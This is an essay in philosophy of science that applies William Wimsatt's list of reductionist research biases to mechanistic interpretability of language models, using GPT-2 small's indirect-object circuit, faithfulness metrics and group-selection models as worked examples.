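# Biases of reductionist research strategies in biology and their counterparts in interpretability

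## How genetics and interpretability take systems apart

Reductionist research explains what a whole system does by studying its parts. Geneticists work this way when they trace a fly's eye colour to a gene. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do much the same when they explain the behaviour of a neural network, such as a language model, by the computations inside it. The method has an excellent record in biology, but the philosopher William Wimsatt argues that it tends to produce a particular error. Researchers simplify the environment before they simplify the system, and then credit the system with effects that depend on both. Wimsatt attributes this error to the method rather than to the organisms studied. If he is right, does the method lead researchers to make the same error with language models?

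Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, first published a list of such errors in 1980, in *Reductionistic research strategies and their biases in the units of selection controversy*, a chapter on the dispute over whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms or groups. Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, extended the list to twenty items, nine of them from 1980, and his 2007 book, *Re-Engineering Philosophy for Limited Beings*, includes a version of the longer list. He calls the items heuristics, meaning problem-solving procedures that take little effort and often work, but are not guaranteed to and fail in systematic ways. A bias, in this usage, is the tendency of such a procedure to err in one direction.

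Wimsatt's answer to whether researchers should avoid reductionist approaches is "No, or at least not necessarily." He wants them to learn where the biases come from so that they can recognise and correct for them. The reviewer of his 2007 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews goes further, saying that on Wimsatt's view a researcher has to start out as a reductionist, because only the attempt shows how much the organisation of the parts matters. Readers can still take his list of biases as an attack on reductionism. A LessWrong post with nearly the same title as the 1980 chapter, *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, reproduced the list with a warning that it was no such attack, and a commenter replied that so long a list amounted to an accusation anyway.

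The word "reductionism" covers several claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) separates the ontological claim that an organism consists of nothing but molecules and their interactions from the methodological claim that biologists do best to investigate organisms at the lowest possible level. Wimsatt's list concerns only method. A biologist can accept that organisms consist of molecules and still doubt that studying molecules is always the best way to understand them. Likewise, nobody disputes that a language model consists of arithmetic on stored numbers, but that leaves open how much one learns by studying the pieces one at a time.

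### Divide, study, recombine

Wimsatt describes the reductionist method as dividing a complex system into parts, studying the parts in isolation, and then recombining the parts and the explanations of what they do to account for some aspect of the whole.

Early genetics shows how well this can work. Gregor Mendel had inferred from crossing peas that parents pass on discrete factors, but he didn't know what the factors were. In 1902 and 1903 the biologists Theodor Boveri and Walter Sutton proposed that they lie on the chromosomes, the threadlike bodies visible in a dividing cell. This divided the system into parts, which Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students then studied, chiefly by breeding fruit flies. In 1911 Morgan traced a mutation that gives flies white eyes to the X chromosome. His group could then use the behaviour of chromosomes to explain, and often predict, which traits offspring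 would inherit together. Wimsatt reproduces a list of ten matches between factors and chromosomes, drawn up by the philosopher Lindley Darden, and notes that only three could have counted as evidence when Boveri and Sutton made their proposal. The other seven were predictions. For example, organisms have many more heritable characters than chromosomes, so some characters must share a chromosome and tend to be inherited together. By Wimsatt's count, the hypothesis had yielded another 43 predictions by the early 1920s.

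The same steps appear in the study of neural networks. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, calls them decomposition, localization and recomposition, and finds them in Cammarata and colleagues' work at OpenAI on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Cammarata's team sorted the neurons in its first five layers into families, traced the connections that make some of them detect curves, and then set the weights of a blank network by hand to reproduce those connections. This tested the decomposition more directly than most biologists can, and the hand-built curve detectors closely resembled the ones that had emerged in training.

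Rabiza argues that since mechanistic explanation succeeded in biology and neuroscience, there is no reason in principle why it should be less fruitful for artificial networks. That seems fair, but if its successes carry over because the method is the same, its errors may too. Wimsatt's 2006 article draws its cases mostly from biology, with some from psychology, and does not discuss language models. Pairing the biases he describes with the habits of interpretability researchers therefore extends his argument, and each pairing needs its own justification.

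### Genes, organisms and environments

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that cells use to make a product, usually a protein. Genes come in versions called alleles. For example, one allele of the gene that Morgan studied gives a fly the usual red eyes, and another gives it white eyes. An organism's genotype is the set of alleles it carries. Its phenotype is its observable traits, such as eye colour, height or behaviour.

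An organism's phenotype depends on both its genotype and its environment, meaning everything outside the organism, including food, temperature and other organisms. Plants with identical genes may grow tall in rich soil and stay short in poor soil. Fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring that organisms of a certain type tend to leave, also depends on the environment. A dark moth may do well on sooty bark, where birds overlook it, and badly on pale bark. Wimsatt therefore treats fitness as a relation between an organism and its environment.

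To find out what a gene does, geneticists often disable it and watch what changes. The resulting organism is called a knockout. If mice without a certain gene grow fat and otherwise similar mice kept under the same conditions do not, the gene has something to do with body weight, at least under those conditions.

### One sentence inside a language model

Given a stretch of text, called the prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", an English speaker expects "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task of completing such sentences indirect object identification and set out to explain how GPT-2 small performs it. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019. It has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which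 is tiny by current standards.

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each name in this task is a single token. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. This list is the starting value of a running sum, called the residual stream, and the model keeps one such sum for each position in the prompt. The sums then pass through twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Each of these components reads the running sums and adds its output to them.

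Attention heads move information between positions. At the final token, "to", a head computes a weight for each token so far, gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the sum at "to". An MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at "to" into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable token. A component's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular prompt.

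Researchers usually score the task by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts from fifteen templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names, places and objects. They found an average difference of 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of prompts, but the right name's average probability was only 49% because many other words could follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model, reports an accuracy of 79.7% on its own prompts. This figure may be lower because the study used a stricter test, in which "Mary" must be more probable than every other word, not just "John".

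Heads and MLP blocks are the parts that the model's designers built, but they are not always the most informative parts to study. A single neuron in an MLP block often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units in a model's activations that they take to represent something. A feature might represent, for example, a name that has already occurred in the prompt. One tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Rabiza describes how Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used such networks, trained on 8 billion data points, to break a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did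 not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

### Cutting out a circuit and scoring it

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. To find one, they need a counterpart of the genetic knockout. Wang and colleagues also call this a knockout, but the more common name is ablation. Researchers replace a component's activation with something uninformative and see how the output changes. Zero is the simplest replacement, but it may be far from the values that later components normally receive. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results and preferred to use an average. For each template, they wrote prompts with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John, and averaged the component's activations over those prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in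 common, such as the grammar, and drops the information about which name occurs twice.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its activation on one specific other prompt. A researcher runs the model on the Mary and John sentence, swaps in one head's activation from a run on a sentence with three different names, and recomputes everything downstream. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops sharply, that head carried information the answer depended on. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, restricts the swap to chosen paths through the network, which separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads.

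Working backwards from the output, the researchers identified heads in the late layers, which they named Name Mover Heads, that attend to "Mary" from the final position and copy the name into the prediction. To check the copying, they calculated what each of these heads would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Next they looked for what steers the Name Movers away from "John" and found a group of heads that suppress attention to the repeated name. That group depends on earlier heads that detect the repetition. Together, the parts find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The whole circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

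How good is such an explanation? The usual test is faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit keeps when researchers ablate everything outside it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compute it as

faithfulness = (circuit − empty baseline) / (full model − empty baseline)

where each term is a logit difference. The empty baseline is the score when no component keeps its own activation and all of them take their values from a counterfactual prompt.

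Suppose the full model scores 3.5, the empty baseline 0.5, and the circuit alone 2.9. Faithfulness is then (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8. Without the subtraction, the circuit would get credit for the 0.5 that the model scores with nothing intact. Rai and colleagues report that researchers usually pick the smallest set of connections that reaches at least 80% faithfulness. Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit that scored 3.8 would have a faithfulness of 1.1. This can happen because some heads in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them can outscore the full model. A circuit that scored 0.2, below the empty baseline, would have a faithfulness of −0.1.

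Faithfulness is an incomplete test of a circuit. Wang and colleagues also required that a circuit contain every component the model uses for the task and no irrelevant ones, and their own circuit failed the hardest of these tests. Faithfulness is still widely used. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that ranked methods of finding circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve across circuits of different sizes, so that no single choice of size decided the ranking.

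*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), which includes the indirect-object circuit among its case studies, reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers perform the ablation often shift the faithfulness score considerably. The prompts matter as well, and Rai and colleagues found that circuits discovered on one variant of a task often do worse on another. If the 26 heads are the system under study, their environment is the sentence about Mary and John and the rest of GPT-2 small, which the researcher has replaced with averages. Like fitness, faithfulness is a property of a circuit in a particular environment.

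## Wimsatt's argument for systematic bias, and his list of twenty heuristics

Wimsatt argues that reductionist errors tend to go in one direction. He bases this on an account of heuristics, which explains how a procedure can err in a regular way, and on a short argument about what people with limited time and money do when they want to explain a system by its parts.

### What makes a procedure a heuristic

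Wimsatt took the idea from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, who had borrowed the word from the mathematician George Polya. For Polya, heuristics were rules of thumb that solved problems often enough to be worth a try. Wimsatt stretches the word well beyond mathematics and computing. He is willing to count the angler fish's tongue, which waggles like bait in its open mouth, as a heuristic for catching smaller fish. He holds that all heuristics share six properties, and allows that there may be more:

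1. A heuristic guarantees nothing. Someone can apply it correctly to correct information and still get a wrong answer, or no answer.
2. It costs less than the procedures it replaces, in memory, computation or some other limited resource.
3. Its errors are systematic, not random.
4. It replaces the original problem with a different but related one.
5. It serves a particular purpose, and a tool that does one job well may do another badly.
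6. It usually descends from other heuristics, so heuristics come in families, like a blacksmith's tongs with near-identical handles and different jaws.

A computer scientist once objected to Wimsatt that a heuristic is only an algorithm that nobody has yet proved correct. His example was alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut by which chess programs skip branches of the tree of possible moves. For years people thought it might skip the best move, until a proof showed that it never does. Wimsatt replies that one might turn other heuristics into guaranteed procedures by listing every condition under which they work, but the list could be so long that the procedure would no longer save effort, which was the reason for using the heuristic. Similarly, studying parts in isolation, as reductionists do, gives the right answer whenever the surroundings make no difference, but finding out whether the surroundings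 matter may take more work than the study itself.

Wimsatt claims that a heuristic's errors are systematic. A heuristic breaks down in certain kinds of cases and not in others. Someone who understands how it works can predict where it will fail, and perhaps repair it. When its errors can have a direction, they lean one way. They may also leave "characteristic footprints" that let a reader work out which heuristic produced a result.

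Early gene mapping, which the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews recounts from Wimsatt's 2007 book, shows what a footprint looks like. Chromosomes sometimes exchange segments before a parent passes them on, and the further apart two genes lie, the more often an exchange separates them. Morgan and his student Alfred Sturtevant therefore used the frequency of separation as a measure of distance. If genes A, B and C lie in that order, the frequency for A and C should equal the frequency for A and B plus the frequency for B and C. Suppose these are 10% and 20%. The rule predicts 30% for A and C. But when an exchange happens in both intervals, A and C end up together again and the experimenter counts no separation. If exchanges in the two intervals are independent, the observed frequency is

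0.10 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.26

This error always puts results below 30%, and further below as the distances grow, whereas a random error would scatter them on both sides. Geneticists could infer the cause from this pattern and build a better model. In 1980, Wimsatt similarly traced mistaken assumptions in models of group selection to the heuristics that had led the modelers to adopt them.

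It is harder to notice when a heuristic replaces one problem with another. A 2008 review of the 2007 book in American Scientist gives the example of plants that prepare for winter when the days grow shorter. Day length is a simple proxy for when the cold will arrive, and it usually works, but it fails in a year with an early frost. In science, the danger is that researchers forget the substitution and present the answer to the easier problem as an answer to the original.

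Wimsatt describes heredity research as a case in which biologists narrowed their question. From Aristotle to the beginning of the twentieth century, they wanted to know both how traits pass from parents to offspring and how traits develop in each individual. Morgan's group explained transmission in great detail but did not explain development. Morgan had complained of this gap in Mendelian genetics in 1909, and the group's best-known critics kept trying to bring development back in. In 1922 Hermann Muller, one of Morgan's students, pointed out that mutations which disrupt an organism in very different ways are all equally heritable. The causes that pass a trait on must therefore differ from the causes that produce it, so researchers could reasonably study transmission by itself, though this still narrowed the question. When biologists later merged genetics with the theory of evolution, they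 largely left out development, and by Wimsatt's account the two fields only came back together around the end of the century. He accepts such narrowing when people recognise it, but thinks they too often claim to have solved the original problem.

Interpretability researchers make comparable swaps. They replace a hard question, such as "How does GPT-2 small work out who receives the apple?", with a related one they can answer in reasonable time, such as "Which attention heads maintain the score on sentences from these fifteen templates?" An answer to the second question may also answer the first, but showing that it does requires separate evidence.

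### From choosing a system to simplifying its environment

The argument for bias has three steps. Wimsatt begins with the choice of something to study. Whoever makes that choice divides the world, W, into a system, S, and its environment, E, which he writes as

W → [S, E]

Whether S is a fly or a circuit, E is everything that the researcher has left outside it.

Wimsatt next assumes what Simon called bounded rationality. Any real system is too complex for people to study in full, so they have to simplify. They pick some properties and ignore others, treat complicated relations as simple ones, and decide which variables to hold constant or randomise.

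The last step in the argument is that reductionists want to know how the parts of a system and their interactions produce its behaviour, so they will focus their limited attention on the inside of the system. Simplifications are necessary everywhere, but the reductionist will "simplify first and more severely" when describing, observing, controlling, modelling and analysing the environment.

Wimsatt checks this with a thought experiment in which a reductionist begins by assuming that the system is uniform and unchanging. Such a system has no parts to analyse. Yet many reductionists start with the same assumption about the environment, and it looks like good practice. A fly without distinct genes or chromosomes would be useless to a geneticist, but a bottle of flies with the same food at the same temperature is a well-run experiment. Similarly, nobody could explain GPT-2 small after assuming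 that all its heads are alike, but a set of prompts that differ only in their names looks like a clean dataset.

The asymmetry depends on where the researcher draws the boundary between system and environment. A researcher who studies a single cell treats the surrounding organ as environment and models it crudely, while one who studies the organ treats it as the system and models it carefully. Wimsatt concludes that researchers can look for bias by redrawing the boundary and comparing the results. He also notes that his description probably fits analytic methods in general, including many that people would not think of as reductionist. The argument would therefore apply to interpretability researchers even if they reject that label.

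The argument so far explains only why a researcher simplifies, which is not in itself an error. Suppose an allele makes a plant 2 cm taller in any soil, and a further 1 cm taller for each unit of nitrogen in the soil. A geneticist grows plants with and without the allele in a greenhouse whose soil holds 3 units, and measures a difference of 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 cm. The figure is correct for that greenhouse. The error comes when the geneticist reports that the allele adds 5 cm without specifying the soil, because 3 of those centimetres require both the allele and the nitrogen. The allele adds 2 cm in soil with no nitrogen and 8 cm in soil with 6 units. The geneticist makes this error by forgetting that "what does the allele add in this greenhouse?" was a substitute for "what does the allele add?" The three steps explain why the substitution happens, and the fourth property of heuristics explains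 why people overlook it.

### The twenty heuristics

Wimsatt regards each item on his list as this same way of simplifying, applied to a particular scientific activity. He groups the items under five headings. He does not name items 14 to 18, so the table uses short descriptions for them.

| No. | Heuristic | What the researcher does | First listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| | *Biases of conceptualization* | | |
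| 1 | Descriptive localization | Describes a relation between system and environment as a property of the system alone | 1980 |
| 2 | Meaning reductionism | Assumes that a lower-level description of a thing changes what its name means, and a higher-level one does not | 1980 |
| 3 | Interface determinism | Assumes that only what crosses the boundary between system and environment matters | 1980 |
| 4 | Entificational anchoring | Explains everything in terms of things at one favoured level, such as genes or organisms | Later |
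| | *Biases of model-building and theory construction* | | |
| 5 | Modelling localization | Looks for a mechanism inside the system, not for one that connects it to other systems | 1980 |
| 6 | Contextual simplification | Simplifies the environment in a model before simplifying the system | 1980 |
| 7 | Generalization | Improves a simple model by elaborating the system and leaving the environment crude | 1980 |
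| | *Observation and experimental design* | | |
| 8 | Focused observation | Does not record environmental variables | 1980 |
| 9 | Environmental control | Holds environmental variables constant and so misses their effects | 1980 |
| 10 | Locality of testing | Tests a theory only for small changes, in the laboratory or on specially bred organisms | 1980 |
| 11 | Abstractive reification | Records only what all cases have in common | Later |
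| 12 | Behavioral regularity | Picks systems that behave regularly, which may be unusually insensitive to their environment | Later |
| 13 | Articulation-of-parts coherence | Combines findings about parts studied under different conditions as if the conditions did not matter | Later |
| | *Functional localization fallacies* | | |
| 14 | Function read from a deficit | Takes a part's function to be whatever the system fails to do without it | Later |
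| 15 | One part, one function | Assumes that each part has one function and each function one part | Later |
| 16 | Overlooked damage | Ignores side effects of the experiment itself | Later |
| 17 | Wrong end or beneficiary | Mistakes a means for an end, or misidentifies which system benefits | Later |
| 18 | Wrong categories | Sorts functions by a mistaken idea of what the system is doing | Later |
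| | *Other important biases* | | |
| 19 | Extra-perspectival blindness | Assumes that a perspective which has explained a lot can explain everything | Later |
| 20 | Tool-binding | Chooses problems to suit a favourite tool | Later |

Wimsatt's example of a wrong end (item 17) is the medical textbook that treats an individual's survival as the purpose of its organs, whereas to an evolutionary biologist survival matters only as a means to producing fertile offspring. For wrong categories (item 18), he borrows a joke from the psychologist Richard Gregory, who wondered whether a car's exhaust pipe might work as a hair-dryer. He connects anchoring at one level (item 4) with the human genome project, where researchers could argue that a complete description at the level of genes would be enough to solve problems at other levels too. He illustrates extra-perspectival blindness (item 19) with past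 excesses, including treating all psychology as a matter of behaviour.

The heuristics also hide one another's biases. Fitness looks like a property of the organism alone (item 1) once an experimenter has fixed the environment (item 9), because the environment then makes no visible difference. An experimenter who keeps no record of the environment (item 8) has no data that could reveal the mistake. If a model fails anyway, a maker who follows a corollary of item 7 blames the crude description of the system's inside, and never that of its surroundings. Wimsatt warns, in a passage quoted in the forum post *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, that the heuristics support each other not only in solving problems but also in "hiding the effects of their respective biases".

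Interface determinism (item 3) is what Wimsatt calls black-box behaviourism, the assumption that all that matters about a system is how it responds to given inputs. A commenter under the same post objected that ignoring a system's insides is surely the quintessential holistic bias, not a reductionist one. Wimsatt's fuller wording in 2006 partly answers this. He says the assumption can produce a reductionist bias when a researcher starts with the system's inputs and outputs, moves to those of its subsystems, and so on downwards, treating the surroundings at each stage as nothing more than a source of inputs. The commenter has a point about black-box analysis that doesn't work downwards in this way.

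### Meaning reductionism

Item 2 concerns the meanings of words. When biologists discovered the structure of DNA, people supposed that the meaning of "gene" had changed. When biochemists discovered that iron plays a crucial part in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, nobody supposed that the meaning of "iron" had changed. Both discoveries connected a familiar thing with another level of organisation, genes with what they consist of and iron with a larger structure it forms part of. Wimsatt thinks that people who treat the two differently are assuming that what a thing is made of settles what it really is. He adds that philosophers who care about meanings therefore lean towards reductionism.

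The assumption could do some damage to research. If "gene" now meant something new, Morgan's breeding experiments and later work on DNA would concern different things, and nobody could carry a finding from one to the other. Biologists do this routinely. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Wimsatt holds that Morgan's gene is the molecular gene under another description, so whatever is true of one must be true of the other. Biologists can see from breeding experiments that some alleles mask others, which is called dominance, but not how they do so. Since both fields study the same genes, molecular biologists can look for the answer in the DNA.

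Words can still change their meaning. Wimsatt thinks few biologists would deny that the genes they study are Mendel's factors, although their ideas about genes have changed radically several times since. The meaning of "dominance" has changed more. Biologists now treat dominance as a matter of degree that can depend on other genes, and an allele may be dominant over one alternative and recessive to another. Much of that change came from looking upward to a gene's context, which meaning reductionism assumes does not change a term's meaning.

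A similar mistake is possible with language models. Suppose researchers trace GPT-2 small's choice of "Mary" to a group of heads that detects the repeated name. Someone might conclude that "the model recognises the repeated name" now just means that those heads are active, and that a network built differently could not recognise it. Yet nobody thinks "attention head" has a new meaning because some heads copy names. The mistake affects how people describe an experiment more than how they run it, and Wimsatt cites no experiment that it spoiled. It is probably the least important item on the list for interpretability researchers.

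### Objections and limits

The argument predicts the direction of errors in assigning credit for an effect, but not their frequency or size. In the greenhouse example, it predicts that the geneticist will credit the allele with all 5 cm, but not whether the nitrogen accounts for 3 cm of that or 0.03 cm. It also does not predict whether 5 cm is too high or too low for the next field, since that depends on the field. Wimsatt supports his list with examples. He does not count how many reductionist studies go wrong or compare them with other kinds of studies. When a commenter on the forum post complained that the list did not compare reductionism with an alternative, the post's author replied that a bias is relative to reality. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether other methods do better.

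Kaiser (2011) reports in *The Limits of Reductionism in the Life Sciences* that even critics of reductionism in medicine accept reductive explanations of acute, simple conditions such as appendicitis or a urinary tract infection, but have doubts about complex diseases and systems. She also describes microbiologists who ask whether they should study a microbe's virulence, its power to cause disease, independently of the conditions inside a susceptible host. Like fitness, virulence that varies from host to host is a relation, but researchers can easily mistake it for a property of the microbe.

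Kaiser's analysis poses a subtler problem for Wimsatt, although she considers his account of reduction promising. She thinks that current discussions leave the term "reductive method" too vague, and identifies three such methods in the life sciences: decomposing a system, focusing on its internal factors, and studying its parts in isolation. She takes focusing on internal factors to include ignoring or simplifying the environment. If this is part of what makes a method reductive, then "reductionists simplify the environment" is close to true by definition and needs no three-step argument. Wimsatt can reply that he defines a reductionist only as someone who wants to explain a system by its parts, and that reductionists neglect the environment because of this aim and their limited resources. The reply works, but it depends heavily on those limits.

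The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reviewer points out that Wimsatt never directly explores the human limitations on which his more realistic picture of the scientist depends. It matters which resource is scarce. Each extra measurement of soil, weather or predators costs a field biologist money, so it is natural to measure less of the environment. An interpretability researcher can store each prompt exactly and run the model on thousands more for very little money, yet Wang and colleagues drew all their prompts from only fifteen templates. Computing power can't have kept the number of templates low. A likelier constraint is the effort of deciding which kinds of sentence matter and writing them, which a researcher interested in the attention heads can easily put off. If so, Wimsatt's argument still holds for language models, but in a weaker form, because a researcher who decides to vary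 the environment can do so at little expense.

The list is less unified than the argument behind it. Wimsatt says that items 4, 11, 19 and 20 can produce holistic errors as well as reductionist ones. For example, someone who explains everything in terms of the individual organism may neglect the groups it belongs to, which is a reductionist error, or its genes, which is a holistic one. Item 16 fits the argument only loosely, since a researcher with no interest in parts can also overlook the damage an experiment does. None of these five was in the 1980 list of nine, which follows more closely from the argument. Even so, Wimsatt concedes that one of the nine, testing a theory only for small changes (item 10), is not specifically reductionist unless it serves to avoid studying variation in the environment. A researcher who finds one of the later heuristics in use has found a possible source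 of error, but cannot assume that it favours the system over its surroundings.

Magnus (1996), in *Heuristics and Biases in Evolutionary Biology*, applies Wimsatt's notion of heuristics and biases to an early twentieth-century dispute over the role of isolation, the separation of one population from the rest of its species. The dispute was between natural historians and mutation theorists, who thought that new species arise through sudden large changes in heredity. Magnus argues that the two sides differed mainly over what makes science good. One side prized replication and wanted experiments to replace every other kind of evidence, while the other wanted as many kinds of evidence as possible to point to the same conclusion. A preference for replication would count against isolation because an experimenter can repeat a breeding trial at will but cannot easily repeat the separation of two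 populations by a mountain range. The neglect of the environment would then come from a standard of evidence and not from an interest in parts. Wimsatt's three steps may therefore describe only one of several routes to the same bias, and a preference for repeatable experiments is not rare among people who study language models.

The reviewer for American Scientist found Wimsatt unfair to the biologists whose errors he diagnoses. They supported individual selection, the view that natural selection works on individual organisms and not for the good of groups. According to the reviewer, all of those Wimsatt names had more nuanced views than he implies. John Maynard Smith, for instance, openly agreed that group selection probably maintains sexual reproduction, though not that it gave rise to it. If the reviewer is right, Wimsatt overstated how far the heuristics misled particular people. Their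 models could still contain the mistaken assumptions, whatever they believed, and the reviewer was persuaded enough to want to rethink the whole debate.

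## Group selection: the models from which the list was drawn

Wimsatt drew his original list from a dispute among evolutionary biologists over whether natural selection can act on groups of organisms. The question matters most for altruistic traits, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* defines as traits that reduce an individual's fitness while increasing another's. An animal that gives an alarm call, for example, may attract the predator while its neighbours escape. Within any group, the animals that keep quiet should leave more offspring, so calling ought to die out. Group selection could still make calling spread if groups with many callers do sufficiently better than groups with few.

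Suppose that an altruistic allele makes up 80% of the copies of a gene in one group and 20% in another of the same size, so that the average is 50%. Selection within the groups works against the allele, and its share falls to 75% and 15%. But the group with more altruists prospers, and contributes 300 gene copies to the next generation for every 100 from the other group. The allele's overall share is now

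(0.75 × 300 + 0.15 × 100) / 400 = 0.60

The allele has become rarer in both groups but more common overall. This is possible only because its starting frequency differed between the groups. If both had started at 50%, neither would have had an advantage over the other, and the allele would have declined.

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals sense the size of their population and adjust their breeding for the population's good. George Williams and John Maynard Smith attacked this kind of reasoning, and most biologists came to regard group selection as a weak force. Mathematical models seemed to support them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), modellers typically concluded that group selection needed small groups, little migration and the extinction of entire groups.

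### Wade's review and the migrant pool

In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed these models and found that they routinely relied on several assumptions that biased the results against group selection. *Multilevel selection* (Goodnight 2005) picks out two of them. Nearly all the modellers assumed that the effects of genes add up, so that an allele contributes the same amount whatever other genes accompany it. The early modellers also assumed a migrant pool, in which migrants from all groups mix and the founders of each new group come from the mixture at random.

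The opposite extreme is the propagule pool, in which all the founders of a new group, together called a propagule, come from the same parent group. Real species can fall anywhere between the two extremes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Wade's review, reports that every model of group selection before 1978 used the migrant pool. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*, made the slightly weaker claim that most earlier analyses used it.

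We can calculate how much this assumption matters. Let p be the average frequency of an allele, V the variance of its frequency among the parent groups, and n the number of gene copies that the founders of a new group carry. If ten beetles found a group and each carries two copies, n = 20.

With a migrant pool, all founders come from a source in which the allele has frequency p. Drawing n copies is like tossing n coins that each land heads with probability p. New groups differ only by the luck of the draw, and the variance among them is

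p(1 − p)/n

If each new group has a single parent group, the draw takes place at that parent's own frequency, x. The differences among parents contribute V. Luck contributes x(1 − x)/n for each group, and the average of x(1 − x) over all parents is p(1 − p) − V, because the average of x² is p² + V. The variance among new groups is therefore

V + [p(1 − p) − V]/n = V(1 − 1/n) + p(1 − p)/n

Slatkin uses the same two expressions. With p = 0.5, V = 0.05 and n = 20, the variance among new groups is 0.25/20 = 0.0125 with a migrant pool, and 0.0475 + 0.0125 = 0.06 when each group is founded from a single parent group. The groups with a single parent group are almost five times as variable. They also resemble their parent groups, since 0.05 of the 0.06 comes from differences among those groups and only 0.01 from chance. With a migrant pool, all of the 0.0125 comes from chance, and a new group's frequency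 can't be predicted from that of any particular older group.

Mixing therefore erases the inherited differences among groups in every cycle, but group selection is still possible. If the two groups in the opening example had sent their 400 gene copies into a common pool, the allele would still have risen to 60%, because groups that contribute unequally shift the pool's average. But with a migrant pool and 20 founding copies per group, new groups start near 60%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. If each group instead founds its own daughters, those of the successful group start near 75% and those of the other near 15%, so selection among groups has much more variation to act on in the next round.

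Slatkin's formulas also allow for migration and group extinction. Suppose each group has 100 members, each generation 1% of its gene copies come from an outside source with p = 0.5, and ten founders replace each group that dies out. If no group ever dies out, the variance among groups settles at about 0.050. If a tenth of the groups die out each generation, the variance settles higher, at 0.084, when each new group has a single parent group, but lower, at 0.019, when the founders come from a migrant pool.

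In Slatkin's other model, there is no outside source. Groups exchange migrants with one another, and new alleles arise by mutation. Extinction always reduced the effective number of alleles in the whole collection of groups, and reduced it more when each new group had a single parent group. This does not contradict the earlier result, because that number can fall even while the groups become more distinct from one another. Together, the two results show that the effect of refounding depends on more than where the founders come from.

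Slatkin and Wade (1978), in *Group selection on a quantitative character*, then compared the two kinds of founding in a model with both group and individual selection on a character that varies by degree, like height. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they found that propagule pools maintain much more genetic variance between populations, and so greatly widen the range of conditions in which group selection can be effective.

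### Contextual simplification

Wimsatt uses the migrant pool as his example of contextual simplification, item 6 on his list. For a theorist who explains evolution in terms of organisms and their genes, an organism's group is part of its environment. The modellers simplified that part severely, as one would expect from Wimsatt's three-step argument. With a migrant pool, it makes no difference which group a founder came from. Wimsatt says that the heuristic often "legislates higher-level systems out of existence".

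Wimsatt (2002), in *Using False Models to Elaborate Constraints on Processes*, explains the error by comparing it with a discarded theory of heredity. Many nineteenth-century biologists, including Darwin, thought that offspring blend their parents' characters. If a large population of beakers, half holding red water and half clear, mated this way, they would pair at random, mix their water and share it out. After one generation, a quarter of the beakers would be red, a quarter clear and half pink, and the variance in colour would have halved. It would halve again each generation after that, until selection had almost nothing left to act on. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised this problem against Darwin in 1867. Mendel's discrete factors solved it for organisms.

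While reading Jenkin for a class in 1975, Wimsatt realised that the migrant pool reintroduces blending at the level of groups. This blending is faster than blending between two parents, because a new group inherits from all the older groups at once. He remarks that models using the migrant pool had shown that "under conditions with no groups, group selection is not a significant evolutionary force".

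The direction of the error fits Wimsatt's argument, but its cause is harder to establish. A modeller who assumes a migrant pool can track one number, p, while a more realistic model requires the whole distribution of allele frequencies across groups. That simplification would appeal even to a modeller with no reductionist aims. Slatkin, who showed how much the assumption matters, left geography out of both his models and made every group equally likely to receive migrants. Wimsatt regards this simplification as an error too, because populations tend to found new groups near themselves. The equation he and Wade derived for the loss of variance among groups therefore includes the distance migrants travel, relative to both the range of the species and the spacing of the groups.

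The assumption that gene effects add up fits item 6 less neatly, because whether it counts as contextual simplification depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system is a single gene, the organism's other genes belong to its environment, and averaging over them simplifies that environment. If the system is the organism, the same averaging simplifies its inside. Winther, Wade and Dimond (2013), in *Pluralism in evolutionary controversies*, trace the practice to the geneticist R. A. Fisher, who defined a gene's average effect across all the genetic backgrounds and environments in which it occurs. Sewall Wright, another founder of population genetics, objected that this left out the interactions he thought important.

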